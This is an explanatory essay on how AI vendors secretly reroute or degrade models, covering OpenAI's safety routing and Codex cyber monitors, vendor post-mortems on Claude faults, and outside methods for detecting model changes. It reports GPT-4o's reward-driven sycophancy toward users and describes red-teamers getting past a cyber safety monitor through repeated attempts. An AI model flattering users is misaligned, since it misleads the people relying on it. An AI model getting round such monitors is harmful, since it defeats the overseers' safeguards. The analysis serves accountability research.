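OpenAI had disclosed the policy in advance, but vaguely. When a switch happened, it disclosed the model only to users who asked, and users wouldn't ask unless they suspected a switch. Someone in distress is especially unlikely to ask. Because the router handles each message separately, the question may also go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling answer. Turley explained the switching within about a day of its discovery, but didn't describe what triggered the router or how often this happened.

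Even customers who noticed that ChatGPT was switching models were unsure why. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user said customer support had told them the switching was part of a "safety routing" test, but they still suspected a bug. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that subscribers could not turn the routing off. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater".

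OpenAI had good reason to try routing riskier messages to a more careful model, since GPT-4o had known problems with vulnerable users and the routing let people keep using it for most purposes. There is also a case for not telling users about the switch, because a person in crisis might take a notice about a "safety model" as a rebuke and stop talking. But OpenAI could have put the model's name in small type under the answer, which seems unlikely to upset many people.

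It is also unclear how much the routing helped. A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI attributed this to work with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's default model. The figure therefore can't show whether GPT-4o users benefited from having their messages sent to another model.

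### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to rate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that dangerous but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

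OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A slower model then classifies that material as low-risk, capable of serious harm in the wrong hands, or plainly harmful. OpenAI used the results, among other things, to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples that experts had labelled by hand. The stage caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous model responses, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were actually dangerous. These rates don't carry over to everyday use. Everyday requests are easier to classify, which should reduce false alarms, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which makes a larger share of the flags wrong. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards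 would sometimes block low-risk work because it cared more about catching dangerous requests.

On February 12, a subscriber wrote in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026) that the model had suddenly become much slower that afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. According to a follow-up, the problem came back even after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

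OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, confirmed that automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2 and that legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, might occasionally trigger the monitors. The page doesn't distinguish false flags caused by a cautious threshold from any caused by software bugs. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of rerouting, but the company promised notices in all its other Codex products "in the next few days".

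The safeguards also often applied to whole accounts, so a programmer who had once done something that looked suspicious could lose GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated work until they joined the Trusted Access programme by proving their identity. OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests.

OpenAI disclosed the rerouting in the system card on launch day, and the current version of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) names GPT-5.2 as the substitute. But the most relevant announcement for security professionals, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), told them only that the safeguards might affect their work. Most users got no notice when they were switched and had to check their logs to find out. Afterwards OpenAI explained the mechanism clearly and described how to appeal. It never argued that the rerouting should be secret, but it put the safeguard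 into use before the notices were ready.

OpenAI handles the same problem differently in its API. Its *Cybersecurity checks*, which now covers newer models, states that when suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". A user quoted the same rule for GPT-5.3-Codex in a forum thread also titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. A developer may find this harsher than a fallback, because the software gets no answer. OpenAI may also cut off a whole organisation if the developer hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. But the developer learns that something has happened and can appeal, warn users or choose another model. The Codex subscriber, by contrast, got an answer from GPT-5.2 and had to guess from its speed and style that something was wrong.

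### Should vendors hide a limit?

The main argument for hiding a limit is that a visible one helps the people it is meant to stop. Someone who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through. If the vendor quietly worsens the answer instead, that person can't easily tell a failed attempt from a successful one.

Attackers benefit from repeated attempts. OpenAI hired testers to get past the second stage of its Codex monitor, and in 1,375 hours they found six techniques that worked on all six forbidden test prompts. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own technique in only about ten hours. With 200 attempts per request, that technique succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the prohibited requests in a test set. An attacker who couldn't tell which of the 200 attempts had succeeded would have gained much less.

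Attackers can often detect a hidden limit. Anyone who asks for code that exploits a vulnerability can run it on a test machine to see whether it works. Hiding a limit deprives people of feedback only when an answer is hard to check. Advice about a large training run is hard to check because a bad design choice may not show until someone has spent a lot of money on computing. Honest users can't check such answers either, so hidden limits harm them most on the same kinds of question where the limits work best against attackers.

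Suppose a doctoral student wants to compare two methods of spreading a training run across many chips, and has Fable 5 write the code for both. The hidden safeguard happens to fire only on the request for the second method, so that program runs more slowly. The student concludes that the second method is worse and publishes the result. Reviewers see real measurements and have no reason to suspect the tool, and other groups may then neglect a good method. A frontier lab, which is the safeguard's intended target, would be less likely to be misled, because it has the resources to test the model on problems it has already solved and compare the answers with those of other models.

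Visible limits also make model tests easier to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8, which accounts for a lower score. If Anthropic had weakened those answers without saying so, an outside tester would have measured slightly worse performance without knowing why.

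That 20.9%, a high rate for a programming test, is also the best evidence for Anthropic's other argument, that visible safeguards have to be broader and so affect more innocent people. But a false positive does much less harm when the user can see it. A programmer wrongly flagged by a visible safeguard gets help from Opus 4.8, which is still a strong model, and can check the answer more carefully or go elsewhere. With a hidden safeguard, the same programmer trusts a worse answer. A visible safeguard could wrongly flag people several times as often and still do less harm overall, although nobody has measured the point at which the harms would be equal.

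Anthropic's 0.03% figure also leaves out the damage to trust. Once the company announced that it would secretly weaken some answers, everyone working on large models had a reason to doubt all of Fable 5's answers in their field, including the great majority that Anthropic never touched. Anthropic could have avoided this only by keeping the policy itself secret, which would have been worse.

Vendors can also discourage probing in other ways. OpenAI keeps a running total of suspicious activity for each account and can pass a case to experts, so a person who tries 200 versions of a forbidden request risks losing the account. However, OpenAI admits that banned users may return under new identities. A vendor can also tell users that a safeguard has fired while keeping the exact triggers secret. This gives an attacker some information, but far less than a full explanation would, and honest users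 still learn the most important fact, that the answer didn't come from the model they chose.

Most of this debate doesn't apply to ChatGPT's emotional conversations, because a lonely or grieving person isn't usually trying to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's choices weaken the argument for secrecy in Fable 5's case. The company began replacing the hidden limit within days of the complaints, so hiding it can't have saved much time. It had also used visible fallback for biology and cybersecurity from the first day, even though someone who got past those safeguards could do far more immediate harm than a rival lab with better training software.

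## What vendors' own post-mortems show

In the cases above, vendors weakened or diverted answers on purpose, but they also make models worse by accident. The fullest account usually comes from the vendor's post-mortem, a published explanation of what went wrong and how the company fixed it. OpenAI published one in May 2025 about an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Anthropic published one in September 2025 about faults in its servers, and another in April 2026 about its programming tool, Claude Code.

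### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) begins by explaining how the company updates a model in ChatGPT. Engineers try many small changes to the training, combine the promising ones into a single candidate and test it. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

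For its April 25, 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but adding a signal reduces the influence of the existing ones. In an invented example, a user asks whether a weak business plan is any good. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but when the two signals are averaged, the flattering answer leads by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

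In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that its changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

The candidate did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as training, so sycophantic answers could score well there too. The only warning came from the staff who try out each version by hand, some of whom reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the test liked it, and later described that decision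 as "the wrong call".

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had accepted there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and listed some remedies, but left out the tests and the testers' doubts, so a reader might think that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The second, dated May 2, is much better because it covers the decision to release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of an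 outage.

OpenAI promised to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models from then on. It has kept this last promise unevenly. Five months later, it began sending sensitive conversations to an undocumented model after only a vague notice. It did better in August 2026, when OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), issued on the day of an update, explained that ChatGPT now had a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than Codex did.

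The fuller account also has gaps. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the flattering version. ChatGPT's managers closely watched the rate of daily return, but OpenAI's post refers only to "usage patterns".

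According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the candidate model's sycophancy. OpenAI had written that hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if nobody raised the discussion in the formal review. But OpenAI's account would leave readers thinking that staff had felt only a vague unease, when according to these employees some had already identified the problem.

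The rollback also returned hundreds of millions of people to a model that was still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes that one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In its first statement, OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with April's.

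### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping faults kept it from meeting that aim in August and September 2025.

The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load between servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic didn't say how much worse the answers from those servers were.

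The routing was also "sticky", which means that a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 100 users send 20 requests each, and 1% of the requests go wrong. If the 20 bad answers are spread at random, most users see one or none and think little of it. If they all go to one user, every answer that user gets is bad, and the other 99 can't understand the complaints. This helps to explain why the reports contradicted each other.

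The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to its servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third bug involved how Claude picks tokens. Before Claude's sampling code picks a token, it discards the unlikely candidates. The model is too big for one chip, so the ranking of candidates has to be computed across several. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so rounding differences could change which token ranked first. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed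 the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the top candidates quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, and whether it did could depend on how many requests the server was processing together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic confirmed this bug only on Haiku 3.5, a small model. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

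Anthropic's benchmarks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score hardly changes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's load change. Users had been complaining since early August, and their persistent reports led Anthropic to open an investigation late that month. The company has since built more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the servers customers use.

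Anthropic gave customers partial information along the way. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours because of a faulty rollout. Willison found this notable because complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded, which may be why vendors are slow to believe them. On September 9, Anthropic described two bugs on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and said both were resolved.

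That was too optimistic. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later, and didn't finish fixing the routing on its own platforms until September 16. Amazon's Bedrock still didn't have the fix when the full post-mortem came out on September 17, although the error had never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. Early notices contain mistakes like this, but programmers who read them can at least stop looking for the fault in their own code.

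### Claude Code in spring 2026

The third post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, is about the software around the model. In Claude Code, Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code over sessions that may last for hours. Anthropic made three changes to that software in six weeks and found that each had worsened the tool.

The first change, on March 4, made medium the default reasoning effort. Some users had complained that Opus 4.6 at high effort could think for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company disclosed the change and explained its reasons in a dialog inside the product. In the release note, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness"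 and told users how to change the setting back.

Not everyone saw the notice. One user wrote on Hacker News that they had learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day's work. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7, according to its post-mortem.

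That date is right for only some customers. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, high effort returned on April 7 for business plans and for people who paid through the API or a cloud service. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back on April 22, when the release note in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* announced that their default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)". Anthropic's *Releases v2.1.114 → v2.1.119*, a digest for the same week, lists the same change. For a Max subscriber who kept using Opus 4.6 and did not change the setting, the lower default therefore lasted 49 days instead of 34. It ended two days after April 20, the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues.

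The second change, which Anthropic shipped on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to it. Resending a long conversation takes less computation while Anthropic holds a stored copy, but the company deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of what it was doing and why, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The stored copy also stopped matching the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

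The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Its changelog for that day doesn't mention the fix, though it lists dozens of others, including a minor one to the padding around a login link.

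Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". That may be true across its customers, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions open at the time of writing and estimated spending more time in old sessions than new ones. People with long-running projects also have the greatest need for the model to retain its earlier reasoning.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, it included an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for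 both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It didn't name the test or say how many others showed no drop, so it's hard to know how much the instruction affected users' daily work.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, run broad tests on every prompt change, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits as modest compensation.

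LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) overstates the silence, since Anthropic had announced the first change and discussed the complaints in public. But the company's early explanations were incomplete. On April 6 Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, responded to a customer's analysis of Claude Code logs by pointing to the lower effort default, a February switch that let the model decide how long to think, and a display setting that only hid the reasoning from view. The bug that deleted reasoning was still active that day, and Cherny evidently didn't know about it. For users affected by the bug, following his advice to raise the effort level would not have stopped it from deleting the model's reasoning.

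*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers felt "gaslit" by replies of this kind. It's more likely that Anthropic didn't yet understand its own product than that it knowingly misled customers, as "gaslit" suggests. That is less sinister, but it still gives customers little reassurance.

### Seven, 43 and 50 days

OpenAI published its full explanation 7 days after the April update. Anthropic took 43 days to do so after the first routing error in 2025, and 50 days after it lowered the default effort level in 2026. The table lists each change separately.

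| Change | Began | Ended | Days from start to full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery update | April 25, 2025 | April 29 | 7 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 16 on Anthropic's own platforms | 43 |
| Claude's misplaced tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 23 |
| Claude's faulty shortcut | August 26, 2025 | September 12 for Opus 3 | 22 |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 or 22, depending on the plan | 50, but announced at the start |
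| Claude Code's lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 28 |
| Claude Code's length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 7 |

The six- or sevenfold difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays is a poor measure of their relative candour, because the faults were not equally easy to notice. OpenAI had one fault, which reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users within two days and which anyone could recognise from a single absurd compliment. Anthropic's routing error initially affected fewer than 1% of requests to one model. Excluding the effort default, which Anthropic explained the same day, also shortens the longest delay in 2026 from 50 days to 28.

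The totals also depend on which date the vendor counts from. OpenAI counts from the April update, but if the late-March version was already too sycophantic, as Altman's post implies, users waited about five weeks for an explanation.

In all three cases, the company published its full explanation within about three days of the last main repair. The long delays before publication therefore seem to have come mostly from failing to find the faults. Better monitoring would do more to shorten these delays than a rule about when to publish.

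A much earlier warning would still have helped customers. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most value a signal during the incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic had begun looking into the Claude Code complaints in early March. Saying so on its status page would have caused it some embarrassment, but it would have saved some customers days of doubting their own work.

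### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic has worded its assurance that it does not intentionally degrade its models in three ways. On September 9, 2025, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". In its post-mortem eight days later, it ruled out only reductions "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 it dropped the qualifications and wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

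Forty-seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its hidden limit on AI development work. The narrow version is consistent with that limit, because Anthropic was trying to hold back rival developers, not to save computing power. The two broad versions no longer hold as descriptions of company policy. The April sentence could still have been true when Anthropic wrote it, and the company probably meant to deny that it was rationing. But customers will reasonably take "never" to cover the following June.

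Even in April, the sentence was true only on a generous reading. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its own tests that this would make the model slightly less intelligent. It could reply that the model itself was unchanged and that anyone could turn the effort back up. That is a fair defence of the decision, but users judge the product as they experience it, including its default settings.

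Many customers suspected that the real reason was a shortage of computing power. As grounds for this, Nolan notes that Anthropic had suffered outages, capped usage at peak hours, and shown some new customers a price list on which the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code. The company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. All three changes to Claude Code were also meant to reduce the number of tokens Anthropic had to process, and Cherny described medium effort as a good trade-off between intelligence and "latency/cost".

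However, the reasoning bug made Anthropic process more tokens from scratch, so it can't have been a deliberate saving. The company also went back to high effort and reset everyone's limits, which it would have been unlikely to do in a severe shortage. Cost probably played some part in the effort decision and none in the bug. An outsider can't be much more certain, because a company would have made the same change whether it wanted faster answers or lower bills.

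### What a vendor leaves out of its own account

Vendors choose which incidents to write up. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the faults. All three post-mortems followed days or weeks of public complaint. In every case the change had passed the company's tests and users had noticed the harm, so a fault too slight for users to notice would probably have gone undetected. The three documents can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

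Outsiders can check some causes better than others. Anthropic gave the engineers who had written the faulty TPU shortcut a small program that reproduced the error, so people outside the company have seen that bug. It also published the 25-word instruction, and anyone with API access could test the model with and without it. But only Anthropic has the records of where its routers sent requests in August 2025, and only OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery goes away.

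In a post-mortem, admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust than its excuses. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is very likely true, because the company gained nothing by revealing it. But a company can make one damaging admission and still leave out a worse one. OpenAI left out its finding that people returned more often to the flattering version of the model, which the public learned only because employees talked to reporters.

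Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the causes of the Claude Code problems "in full". But on April 6, about five hours after the first reply, Cherny posted another reply, which discussed five sessions a user had submitted. All five had run at high effort, so the new default effort level hadn't caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that the cause was a February change that let the model decide how long to think, and wrote that the team was investigating.

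Users who turned that feature off disagreed about whether it helped. One reported a huge improvement, but the user who had submitted the sessions soon posted more failures. Anthropic may have investigated the feature and ruled it out as a cause, but the post-mortem doesn't mention it. If the feature did contribute, the first harmful change dates from February 9, and the delay was at least 73 days.

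## What outsiders can detect by testing

A vendor can look up which model answered a request, but a customer sees only the answer. Answers vary at random even when the model stays the same, so an outsider testing for a change has to show that the answers differ by more than they normally do.

In a well-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT and found large differences. The usual objection is that a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a loss of ability. For example, if a new version starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the answer unedited will record a failure, even though the code itself may be as good as before. The new format is still a problem for customers whose software expects bare code.

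*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these versions were openly different, so the study didn't test whether a supposedly unchanged model had changed. Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One token and its probabilities

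Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for each token, usually 5 to 20 of them. These log probabilities reveal much more than the chosen token does, but they fluctuate even when the same prompt is repeated. This happens because the server processes each request in a batch with other people's, which affects rounding, and because successive requests may run on different chips.

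Log-probability tracking copes with this noise by averaging. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and repeats this several times for the old model and the new one. For each candidate token, the tester then works out its average log probability in the old responses (a) and in the new ones (b). If a token is missing from one response's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The test statistic S is the average gap across all n tokens seen:

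S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

In an invented example, a tester sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and only two tokens appear on the list. Monday's log probabilities for "It" are −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 and −0.50. Their average is −0.50, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. The other values vary just as little within each day.

| Candidate token | Monday's average | Tuesday's average | Gap |
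|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50 (61%) | −0.70 (50%) | 0.20 |
| "You" | −1.20 (30%) | −0.90 (41%) | 0.30 |

S is therefore (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. To judge whether that is more than noise, the tester uses a permutation test, which pools all eight responses, splits them at random into two groups of four and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If the model didn't change, it shouldn't matter which day a response came from, so many of the random splits should produce an S as large as 0.25.

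There are 70 ways to choose four responses out of eight. Only the true split and its mirror image keep the two days' responses separate and give an S of 0.25. Exchanging even one response between the groups roughly halves S. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tester concludes that something changed. With more responses there are too many splits to list, so the software tries a random selection of them.

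Someone who saw only the chosen words would need about 300 answers from each day to have a good chance of noticing that the probability of "It" had fallen from 61% to 50%.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure how small a change their method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They retrained some copies on as little as one example, deleted part of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with model equality testing, an older method that compares longer answers. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered copy than to the original, so guessing would score 0.5.

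| Method | Accuracy | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the lead over the algebra questions is uncertain. The method's main advance is its lower price. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, compared with one in sixteen for the algebra questions and one in two for model equality testing. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that leaves the model very close to the original.

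### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each endpoint was one model as sold by one provider. They didn't know when the providers had changed anything, so they set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

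An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The Monday and Tuesday change, at 0.25, would not have counted, so the field study was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the original. That share partly reflects the sample. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mostly sell closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the total observation time and the other three changes. That is roughly one change per endpoint every four years, compared with one a year at the other seven providers, but three changes are too few to give a reliable rate.

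Tests detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is decent evidence that those models stayed much the same, and that not every vendor is constantly changing its models.

In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's reply was the closest to a confirmation, and it sounds more like a description of routine maintenance than of something it was hiding, but customers still had no way to learn what had changed.

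A provider could defeat the method by recognising the letter "x" and returning a stored reply, but anyone who discovered this would have good evidence of deception. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models from many providers. This blocked the method's one-token requests there, but they still worked on OpenAI's own API, so the company probably wasn't trying to stop the monitoring.

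### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them. The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the software should always pick the likeliest token, so most prompts produce the same first word every time, even after a small change to the model.

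For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations on the server determine which one the model outputs. The researchers call these prompts border inputs. If a model answers such a prompt with "It" half the time and "You" the other half, even a slight update can break the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. In their analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal of a small change vanishes if one token leads but grows without limit if two or more are tied.

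To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each. If two answers to each prompt were still equally likely, the chance that the three new answers would match for every prompt would be about one in a thousand. In the laboratory, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

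Daily checks of 53 live API endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One was a model replacement that the host, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog. On January 29, it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

### Is it the model on the label?

Tracking compares an API with its own past, so it can't detect an inference host that has been selling a cheaper model under a better-known model's name from the first day. To detect that, the tester needs the genuine model for comparison.

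In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers from the API to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and the same number from a genuine copy of the model. They then count the positions at which two answers have the same character. If both sources run the same model, an API answer and a genuine one should match at about as many positions as two answers from the same source. In an invented example, two genuine answers match at 30 positions on average, two API answers at 34, and one of each at 24. The distance between the sources is then 30 + 34 − 2 × 24 = 16, and a permutation test can show whether 16 is more than chance would produce.

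In simulations, this test caught a typical distortion, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights, even after the researchers allowed for two common levels of numerical precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one task, its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version gave less varied answers. A different sampling setting could explain that, so the results don't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

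A dishonest host might notice the same prompt arriving ten times and send it to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending ordinary user questions once each. For each question, the tester also generates 100 answers with a genuine copy of the model. The tester scores every answer, including the API's, by how low its tokens ranked among the genuine model's candidates, then notes where the API's answer falls when the answers are sorted by score. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall at any position, so over 100 questions the positions should spread evenly. If they bunch at one end, the models differ.

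The rank-based test was usually better than model equality testing at detecting weights stored in 4 bits, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. A host that moderately lowers the precision would probably go undetected. The rank-based test was also less easily misled by trivial differences in output. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test mostly passed it. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, model equality testing flagged the hosted version only 21% of the time.

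### API-TAIL and partial substitution

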